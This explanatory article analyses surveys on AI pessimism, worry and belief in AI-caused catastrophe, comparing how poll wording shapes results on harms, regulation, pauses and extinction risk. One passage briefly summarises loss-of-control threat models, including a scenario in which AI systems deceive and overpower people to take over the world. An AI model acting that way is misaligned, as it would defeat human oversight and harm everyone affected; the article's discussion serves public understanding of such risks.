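# Belief in AI catastrophe and general pessimism about AI: what surveys show

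## What is the difference between disliking AI, worrying about it and expecting catastrophe?

Most people in recent polls expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, but far fewer firmly expect it to end humanity, and fewer still consider that one of their main concerns. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of US adult citizens, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race, including 18% who were very concerned.

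Some people fear that AI systems may exceed human abilities and then kill people on a vast scale or permanently take control of the world. Some of the best-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take this risk seriously, and in May 2023 many scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others think the idea is close to absurd. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Members of the public rarely publish such estimates, so evidence about their views comes from surveys. Survey questions about AI measure at least five different things.

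### Five things that polls run together

*Sentiment* is whether a person feels AI is good or bad overall, which is separate from how likely they think any outcome is. An illustrator who lost commissions to image generators may loathe AI and have no view about human extinction. An engineer may love working with AI and still think there is a one in five chance that it causes a catastrophe.

*Worry* is how much an outcome troubles a person, which depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it seems. *Catastrophe probability*, known in the field as p(doom), is the chance a person gives that AI causes human extinction or comparably permanent ruin. The *high-probability group* is everyone whose p(doom) exceeds a threshold, which is one half unless otherwise stated.

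*Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high a person ranks it against other issues. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?*, an article on public opposition to industrial projects, points out that perceived risk rises and falls with public attention even when the probability and severity of the harm stay the same. It attributes these changes to salience.

A *committed believer* belongs to the high-probability group and also ranks the danger among their main concerns or acts on it, for example by changing career or giving money. Identifying such people takes several survey questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard book talk, separately measured how probable people thought a catastrophe was, how confident they were in that judgement, and whether they thought the risk should be a global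 priority. Even these measures don't establish commitment, because people can agree that the risk should be a global priority without saying what it should outrank.

### What p(doom) leaves open

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method for estimating it, and notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Disempowerment here means that people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

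People can give very different probabilities of doom while expecting similar outcomes, because they define doom differently. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay against using the term, imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only extinction, gives 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob sees little danger of humans losing control, but he thinks it 95% likely and accepts that outcome. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* distinguishes AI takeover, extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, and the loss of everything of value.

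The date matters as much. King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists death from AI within five to ten years and within 80 to 200 years among the things people might mean by the term. When it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter observed that someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end, but that a later kind of AI will be hard to control, could sensibly give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

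Some people also answer on a condition that they do not state. Many estimates assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the relation is simple:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, if AGI)

A person might see a 60% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 70% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. With the same beliefs, they would be counted in the high-probability group if they reported the conditional 70% but not if they reported the overall 42%.

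Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whose own estimate is near the top of the range, objects to the term "p(doom)" for a related reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argues that the probability should depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people who give the same number may disagree wildly about how things work. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction, which is a good question for specialists but would be hard to put to a random sample of the public.

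Last, the number doesn't show what a respondent thinks would cause the catastrophe. In a *misuse* scenario, people do the damage, for example by using AI to design a pathogen. In a *loss of control* scenario, AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two versions of the second scenario. In Holden Karnofsky's, AI systems deceive and overpower people until they have taken over the world. In a slower one by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, several social systems each drift away from human influence, and the danger comes from how they interact. A respondent who fears bioterrorists can give the same figure as one who fears a machine takeover but want quite different laws.

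### Worry and probability are separate scales

Crossing worry with catastrophe probability gives four kinds of people. The four below are invented, but none is far-fetched.

| | Low catastrophe probability | High catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| **High worry** | A parent of young children who gives a 5% chance and finds that intolerably high | A software developer who gives 70%, has stopped saving for retirement and donates to campaigns for a pause in AI development |
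| **Low worry** | An accountant who gives less than 1%, drafts letters with a chatbot and regards it as ordinary software | A retired engineer who gives 60%, thinks nobody can stop it and gets on with the garden |

The parent's views are consistent, because a person can think catastrophe very unlikely and still reasonably fear it more than nearly anything else. In technical risk analysis, the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by the magnitude of the harm. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) contrasts this definition with the broader idea of risk that most people hold. By the technical definition alone, a 5% chance of killing about eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, before counting anyone who would have been born later. A pollster who counted the parent as someone who expects AI to end humanity would overstate the parent's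 estimate of the probability by a factor of about ten.

The engineer's combination of a high number and no worry is harder to explain, and people could have quite different reasons for it. Some would welcome the outcome, while others may feel helpless or expect to die before it happens. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in October 2025 in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes a niche but influential group in the industry who are untroubled that AI might push humanity aside. It names Google's co-founder Larry Page, who held that digital life is a desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton. They illustrate the missing worry better than the high number, since people can be untroubled by a possibility without thinking it likely.

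Economic theory also suggests why someone might expect catastrophe and do little about it. In the model presented in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the prospect of extinction makes people prefer to consume now rather than invest in a future that may not arrive. Preventing extinction is itself an investment in that future, so acknowledging the risk can weaken the incentive to reduce it. This is a theoretical result, and *The Paradox of Doom* concedes that extinction may seem distant, speculative and easier to ignore than one's own death. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a higher p(doom) always brings more alarm or more action.

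The developer in the remaining high-probability cell is a committed believer because they donated money and stopped saving. Someone who also put the chance of catastrophe at 70% and lost sleep over it, but ranked the danger below rent and health care and did nothing about it, would be in the same cell but would not be a committed believer.

### Why worry and judged likelihood come apart

Decades before anyone polled the public about AI extinction, psychologists were studying the difference between fearing a hazard and thinking it probable. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes research on how people judge hazardous activities and technologies when asked to evaluate them. This research traced much of the variation in those judgements to two qualities of a hazard. One is dread, which combines a lack of control, fearful feelings and the potential for catastrophe. The other is unfamiliarity,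 which is greatest for harms that are new, hard to observe or slow to appear. A hazard can rate high on both qualities even if its probability is low.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) turned findings of this kind into a general account. It argues that feelings about a risk come not only from estimating it but also directly from how vividly a person can picture the outcome, how near it seems and what they have lived through. Probability affects these feelings much less. Standard theories of choice treat feelings as a by-product and assume that people act on a combined estimate of how likely and how bad each outcome is. In the paper's account, when feelings and estimates disagree, the feelings often determine what people do.

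Their clearest evidence comes from experiments in which participants waited through a countdown, knowing the probability that a painful electric shock would follow. Researchers measured their fear by recording heart rate and skin conductance. Stronger shocks produced more arousal, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero.

Money shows a similar pattern. In a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that Loewenstein and colleagues report, people said what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or to avoid a brief, painful shock:

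| Probability of the outcome | Price to avoid losing $20 | Price to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People paid roughly in line with the odds to avoid the dull loss, but a 99-fold increase in the probability of the frightening one raised the price by less than half. Vividness also distorts what people will pay. They offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorist acts than for insurance against death from all causes, although the second policy includes the first. Flood insurance, which covers a risk people don't picture vividly, sells badly even with heavy subsidies.

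None of these experiments concerned AI, and a shock in the next minute is very different from extinction in some future decade. Still, the findings could plausibly extend to AI. Someone who vividly pictures hostile machines from films may be very frightened by a 2% chance of catastrophe, while someone who accepts an abstract argument for a 60% chance may feel almost nothing. The worried parent's survey answer also becomes harder to interpret, because it would be the same whether the parent had weighed a small chance against an enormous loss or had simply pictured the loss and been afraid.

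Questionnaire results are more mixed than laboratory results. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found that worry and perceived risk correlate only weakly, even when both questions concern the same hazard. YouGov's 2023 survey showed a mild version of this, with respondents ranking an act of God above AI as a likely cause of the end of humanity but below AI as a concern. However, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a survey of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 other people, found that probability judgements largely drove worry, and that worry largely explained how much people wanted something done.

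The two sets of findings can be partly reconciled. In the shock experiments the researchers set the odds, whereas in a questionnaire people give their own estimates, which fear may well raise. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for unrelated causes of death. Worry and probability estimates therefore tend to influence each other to some degree, but a question about one is a poor substitute for a question about the other. Worry may even be the better predictor of who wants action.

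### The pessimist who rejects doom

The table doesn't measure sentiment, so it groups a common kind of critic with the calmest people. The *hype-sceptical pessimist* thinks AI is unreliable, oversold and harmful, and for those reasons doesn't believe it could end humanity. In this person's view, AI systems invent facts, degrade work and enrich a few companies, which talk about superintelligence as advertising. Such a person may be angrier about AI than anyone in the high-probability group while giving a p(doom) near zero.

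*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks individual speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records several arguments of this type. One is that fear of doom crowds out real concerns and can help people who want to control regulation. Another is that AI systems can't form the intentions or make the decisions that doom scenarios attribute to them, so it is a mistake to assign those scenarios any probability. The study classes these arguments as "optimistic", which is a fair label for views about extinction but not for the broader views of a critic who thinks AI is wrecking education.

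In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, respondents who expected future AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. This links the tool view to doubt about catastrophe but not to dislike of AI, because a person can see AI as a tool and be very happy with it.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a kind of halo effect in which people see whatever they dislike as both high in risk and low in benefit. In reality, risks and benefits tend to rise together, because people tolerate dangerous activities only when they get something in return. The halo effect matches how hype sceptics, who dislike AI and doubt its abilities, see AI in daily life. It should also raise their estimate of the risk of extinction, but that estimate stays low because they think AI is not capable enough to take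 over the world. A pollster who asks only whether AI will do more harm than good will get the same answer from them as from people who firmly expect catastrophe.

### How pollsters find and sort these people

A *probability sample* is chosen at random from the population, for instance from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of inclusion. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for small rewards. YouGov drew its 1,000 respondents in April 2023 from such a panel, matched them to a random sample from a large government survey and weighted the answers to resemble the population. This corrects for traits such as age or education, but not for whatever else makes people volunteer. The form of the question matters too. A *closed question* offers set answers, which prompts respondents to think about the subject. An *open question*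 lets people answer in their own words, so it is a better test of salience, because somebody who names AI unprompted was already thinking about it.

A *false positive* is a respondent counted in a group they do not belong to, such as a panel member who clicks "very likely" just to finish the survey. *Latent class analysis* is a statistical method that infers hidden groups from patterns in people's answers to several questions. If a survey asked about AI's usefulness, its everyday harms and its power to end humanity, the method could in principle separate hype sceptics from believers, whom a single question about harm would lump together.

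## What is the public pessimistic about, and what does it want done?

In polls, Americans who expect AI to harm their country outnumber those who expect it to help by more than two to one. Those who expect harm are still not a majority, because about a third of respondents expect equal good and bad effects and others aren't sure.

The Pew Research Center surveyed a probability sample of 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, 31% expected both equally, and 13% weren't sure. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI to affect them badly and 23% expecting it to affect them well.

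Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got almost the same result for a shorter period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a probability survey, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. It asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years. In the spring, 17% expected a positive impact, 42% a negative one, and 32% an equal mix. In the summer, the figures were 18%, 39%, and 35%. The margin of error was about 3.5 points, so these small shifts may be chance.

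Neither question specifies a harm, so the 21% who chose "very negative" in Annenberg's summer wave could include pessimists who think AI is overhyped as well as people who expect it to end humanity. Telling these groups apart requires questions about particular harms.

### The harms people expect

Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life, seven in the spring and six in the summer. Because the two sets come from different survey waves, small differences in rank mean little.

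| Area | Positive | Negative | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | Summer |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 12% | 51% | Summer |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% | Spring |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% | Summer |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% | Spring |
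| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | Spring |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% | Spring |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | Spring |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | Summer |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | Spring |
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | Spring |

Apart from jobs, the areas at the top of the table are ones where the internet was causing problems long before chatbots, such as leaked data, unsafe websites and false news. People expect AI to bring more of the same. Pew also found that 71% of respondents thought AI would make their personal information less secure, while only 3% thought it would make it more secure.

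People are again more worried about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. While 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of people with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. The China figures are harder to interpret, because a "negative" impact on competition could mean America falls behind or the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Three in ten weren't sure how to answer the China question.

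Medical research is the one area where optimists clearly outnumber pessimists. Even among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, slightly more expected it to have a positive effect there (31%) than a negative one (27%). Most people seem to judge each use of AI separately. If they simply loathed AI, the halo effect described earlier would lead them to rate it poorly everywhere.

The list of 13 areas doesn't include human extinction, AI systems escaping human control, or AI helping somebody build a weapon. It therefore can't show how much the fear of catastrophe adds to overall pessimism, but it does show that people have plenty of other reasons to be pessimistic.

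Some pollsters have asked people to choose between two fears about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters were asked whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

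### Data centres are a separate grievance

Some kinds of hostility to AI have also grown while others have not. In the spring, 49% of Annenberg's respondents opposed building new data centres, which house the computers that run AI, in their area. By the summer 61% did, and strong opposition had risen from 31% to 44%. The unrounded rise in overall opposition was 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise.

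If a general dislike of AI explained both answers, they should have risen together. A comparison of heavy users with non-users also suggests that it doesn't explain both. In the summer wave, among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% rated its effect on the country as positive and 29% as negative. Among non-users, 9% rated it as positive and 54% as negative. Yet the two groups opposed a data centre in their area at similar rates, with 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users against it.

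Some of the largest increases in opposition to data centres were among groups where it had been fairly low in the spring. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 and over, although the older group's view of AI in general hardly changed. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a report on a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, mentions neighbours' anger about noise, and Annenberg's spring release mentions energy costs. People could have both complaints about a data centre whatever it was used for. Treating opposition to data centres as a measure of fear of AI would therefore suggest a surge of fear in 2026 that answers to the question about AI itself don't show.

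### How far the wording makes the pessimism

Annenberg's spring release calls Americans "broadly pessimistic" about AI, but some polls seem to contradict it. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from the political message-testing firm Blue Rose Research, reports on an online panel survey of 8,559 people in January 2026. In that survey, 44% called themselves optimistic about the "future development" of AI and 41% pessimistic. The Foundation for American Innovation found a similar split among voters, with 42% expecting AI to be more helpful in the future and 39% more harmful.

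The same Blue Rose slide includes a question about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", on which only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic, so the panel wasn't simply more cheerful than usual. The results most likely differ because of the questions themselves. One asks about AI's development, and a person can be optimistic that a technology will keep improving while dreading what it will do to the country. The society question also seems to have given people more ways to avoid taking a side, since 29% weren't sure and the published figures leave another 14% unaccounted for, presumably people who chose a neutral answer.

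Middle options of this kind make polls hard to compare. A rough remedy is to exclude everyone who didn't pick a side and calculate the negative share of the rest. For Pew's question about society, that share is 40 / (40 + 16), or 71%. The table shows the same calculation for other polls, including an Economist/YouGov survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

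| Source | Subject of the question | Positive | Negative | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI's present effect on society | 11% | 39% | 78% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 40% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | The US, next 10 years | 18% | 39% | 68% |
| Blue Rose Research | Society, long term | 18% | 39% | 68% |
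| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Society, long term | 25% | 51% | 67% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | People's day-to-day lives | 34% | 53% | 61% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | The respondent personally | 23% | 31% | 57% |
| Blue Rose Research | AI's future development | 44% | 41% | 48% |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Helpful or harmful in future | 42% | 39% | 48% |

On questions about society, 39% to 51% of all respondents gave negative answers, but among those who took a side the results are fairly close, at roughly 70% to 80% negative. On questions about people's own lives, that share is nearer 60%. Respondents split evenly only on the two questions about AI's development or its general helpfulness. The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the last column is only a rough guide, but it is hard to find a question about society on which optimists come close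 to outnumbering pessimists.

The middle option also affects whether a survey finds a majority. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good, and 53% said more harm. Pew offered "equally positive and negative", which nearly a third of people chose, and found no majority. "Broadly pessimistic" fairly describes which way opinion leans, but it would be wrong to conclude that most Americans expect AI to be bad for the country, because most people in both Pew's and Annenberg's surveys did not say so.

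People who answer "equally positive and negative" may expect both harm and benefit rather than being undecided. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% agreed with both statements.

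Continental Europeans are especially likely to be neutral or unsure about AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Much of the pessimism in American polls may therefore be specific to English-speaking countries, though two countries are weak evidence for that.

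### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

People agree more about AI's speed than about its effects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll that the AP-NORC Center ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a probability sample of 2,140 adults. Of these, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew had found 63% saying the same in February, Blue Rose 57% and Economist/YouGov 71% in May.

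The complaint that AI is moving "too fast" may not be entirely about AI, however. Blue Rose also found that 57% of Americans think the world in general is moving too fast for them to keep up. Questions about policy are a better guide to what people would accept.

Nearly everyone supports AI policies that sound like ordinary prudence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% thought it very important. Support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", was 86%, with 9% opposed. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. But "guardrails" could mean anything from age checks on chatbots to a veto over the training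 of the largest models, so people who want them might still disagree about almost every specific law.

Support falls as the measures become more drastic. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do. 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on a poll published twelve days earlier, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The two results are reasonably consistent, since Quinnipiac's option to stop sounds more like a temporary pause than a ban.

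In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries whether AI development should pause or continue. The poll was conducted online between 13 and 15 September. Respondents could choose a pause, on the grounds that AI is already advanced enough and pausing would reduce the risks, or continued development in the hope of significant benefits. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48% of Americans preferred a pause, 31% preferred to continue and 22% didn't know. A pause was the most popular answer in all six countries but rarely had a majority. Support for it ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, while between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue, according to the Greek news site topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026).

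A year earlier the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had reported much higher support in the United States. Just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Opinion may have changed since, but it is unlikely to have moved towards less caution, and the wording is a likelier cause. Few people will say they want to continue before AI is shown to be safe, whereas Politico's question reminded them what they might give up. In the same Future of Life Institute survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of the sample must have endorsed both that and an immediate pause, although AI companies can't do both at once. Many people seem to have been approving of caution in general without choosing between policies.

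Support for caution also falls when a question makes plain that it could mean falling behind other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Politico's question asked people outright whether they would accept falling behind for the sake of safer AI. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that the French were almost evenly split, with 42.6% willing and 40.2% unwilling. In Britain and Canada, about 53% were willing. Among the French, 50.3% of men and 31% of women would take risks to keep up.

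### Why people who doubt extinction want limits

Pessimists about AI want more regulation, but so do many optimists. In Annenberg's spring wave, 83% of people who expected a "very negative" impact said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 43% of those who expected a "very positive" impact, few of whom can think AI will probably kill everyone.

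Part of the explanation is that regulation can address harms people already see. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main concern was a line of self-driving trucks on the motorway and the loss of his own job. A pollster who had only his answer about human control could easily mistake that concern for a fear of killer robots.

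Distrust of the companies is just as widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly. In May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that big majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine. People who suspect a company's motives have a reason to want it inspected, whether its AI is dangerously capable or just works badly.

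Distrust of AI companies can lead people to doubt the danger and still want regulation. In Politico's French sample, 25.4% thought that AI workers who warn of extinction were doing so as marketing, to make their products look powerful, while 49.2% thought they sincerely believed it. People who suspect marketing could want these companies under much tighter control without fearing extinction themselves.

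Trust in the government is hardly higher. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, and 39% of AP-NORC's said they could trust neither party to handle AI well. People are asking for rules from institutions they expect to write them badly. This distrust may limit how much authority over AI they would give those institutions, which a question about "guardrails" can't measure.

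Another reason is caution about small chances, which would be a good reason even for someone who trusted the companies completely. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 1% and thinks independent safety tests would halve it. With about eight billion people alive, the tests would prevent 0.005 × 8 billion, or 40 million, expected deaths, which is a strong reason to accept a delay in releasing the next chatbot. Few respondents do this calculation, but many may share the intuition behind it, and those people would all fall far below the 50% threshold for the high-probability group.

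A person might also think catastrophe likely but oppose a pause, because they think a less careful country would then develop advanced AI first, or that no law could work. Age differences are another reason not to infer one attitude from another. Pew found that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting harm, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. But in the Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg's summer wave did not find the same gap, with 74% of the under-30s and 70% of the oldest group saying the government had done too little.

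Support for these measures is weak evidence of belief in catastrophe, partly because so many people support them. Suppose that 10% of adults expect AI to end humanity and that all of them support independent safety standards. Since 86% of all adults support the standards, these believers make up 10/86, or about 12%, of supporters. Knowing that someone supports the standards therefore raises the chance that they expect catastrophe only from 10% to 12%. Support for a pause is better evidence, because fewer people want one. But if the same 10% all chose the pause in Politico's American sample, they would be only 10/48, or about one in five, of the people who did.

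## How many people say AI is likely to end humanity?

In September 2026, one poll found that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another found that 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. These results are compatible because the first pollster asked how big the risk was, while the second asked how concerned people were about it.

Most pollsters who ask about extinction offer worded answers, such as "significant risk" or "somewhat concerned", instead of asking for a percentage. The 17% comes from Public First's survey for Politico, which also asked about pausing AI development. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that survey's three highest answers. The 73% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked its panel about the end of the human race.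 CBS News and Yahoo have both used YouGov's panel for their own questions.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults, online | How big is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026; US adults, random phone numbers | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
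| CBS News/YouGov | 16 to 18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults, opt-in panel | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | How concerned are you, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025; US adults, opt-in panel | How likely is AI to destroy humanity someday? | Likely 53% |

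Only Quinnipiac used a probability sample. According to its *Participant Privacy Notice*, its interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, and it may also text people an invitation to a web survey. About 15% of respondents are missing from Politico's answers, presumably because they didn't know.

The CBS question is about something milder than extinction. An AI system that shut down a hospital's computers would have harmed people on its own, so someone can worry about that without thinking about the end of humanity. The other four questions concern human survival, but none sets a date, so respondents may be thinking of different periods.

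### What each kind of wording picks up

Asked how concerned they are, two of the four invented people described earlier would say "very concerned": the developer, who gives a 70% chance of catastrophe, and the parent, who gives 5% but finds that intolerable. The retired engineer gives 60% but carries on as usual, and might well say "not very concerned", as the accountant would. If "very concerned" answers were used to count the people who think catastrophe is likely, the count would wrongly include the parent and might leave out the engineer.

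Quinnipiac's wording is even weaker, since it says only that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. YouGov's "will cause" is stricter, and 45% of its respondents were concerned, compared with 73% of Quinnipiac's. Part of the gap arises because 18% of respondents in YouGov's online survey chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding those people, the shares are 54% and 74%, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20.

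Timing may explain some of the rest, since Quinnipiac polled after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's newest results fit that explanation. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If moderates were somewhere in between, roughly half the country was concerned by then.

Some people may also use a question about extinction to express general unease about AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March how concerned people were about AI in general, 38% said very and 42% somewhat. When it asked about human survival in September, the figures were similar, at 38% and 35%. YouGov's respondents, however, distinguished extinction from other harms. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, while between 37% and 63% were very concerned about each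 of 15 other possible results of AI, such as biased decisions and fake videos.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argued that the wording of YouGov's question probably biases the answers. The question does name a frightening outcome and invite concern before people have considered whether it is likely. A YouGov survey from February 2026 gives some reason to take this criticism seriously. It asked about the danger that "a technology", rather than AI, would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this share should have been at least as high as the 45% for AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it resembles the result of an experiment in which people offered more for flight insurance that covered terrorism than for flight insurance that covered every cause of death.

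Politico's question comes closer to measuring probability, but the size of a "risk" also depends on how bad the outcome would be. The parent, who puts the chance of everybody dying at 5%, and the developer, who puts it at 70%, could both reasonably call the risk "significant".

People use "likely" loosely. It ought to mean more than an even chance, in which case the parent would say no and the developer and the engineer would say yes. In April 2023, YouGov asked separately about nine possible causes of human extinction. 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 67% for a world war and 44% for AI. At least 14% must therefore have called both nuclear weapons and AI likely (70 + 44 − 100). Humanity can end only once, so these people can't have given both causes more than an even chance unless they were picturing an AI that launches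 the missiles. Many of them probably took "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "quite possible".

A careful respondent who put the probability at 70% would not choose "almost certain". The developer and the engineer both belong to the high-probability group, but in Politico's survey they would probably have chosen "significant risk", along with some people who put the probability at 10% or 20%. If everyone answered carefully, the true size of the high-probability group would be between the 17% who chose "almost certain" and the 37% who chose either of the top two answers.

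Which party people support doesn't seem to make much difference to whether they think destruction is almost certain. According to Blaze Media, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters gave that answer. The two groups differed more on the next answer down, "significant risk", which 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose.

### How 63% became a headline

Politico summed up its own survey with the line that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes. The figure is the sum of three answers:

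17% (almost certain) + 20% (significant risk) + 26% (moderate risk) = 63%

The mildest of the three answers contributes the most to the total. The total counts somebody who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone the same as somebody who sees a moderate risk, perhaps one they see as similar to the risk of a house fire.

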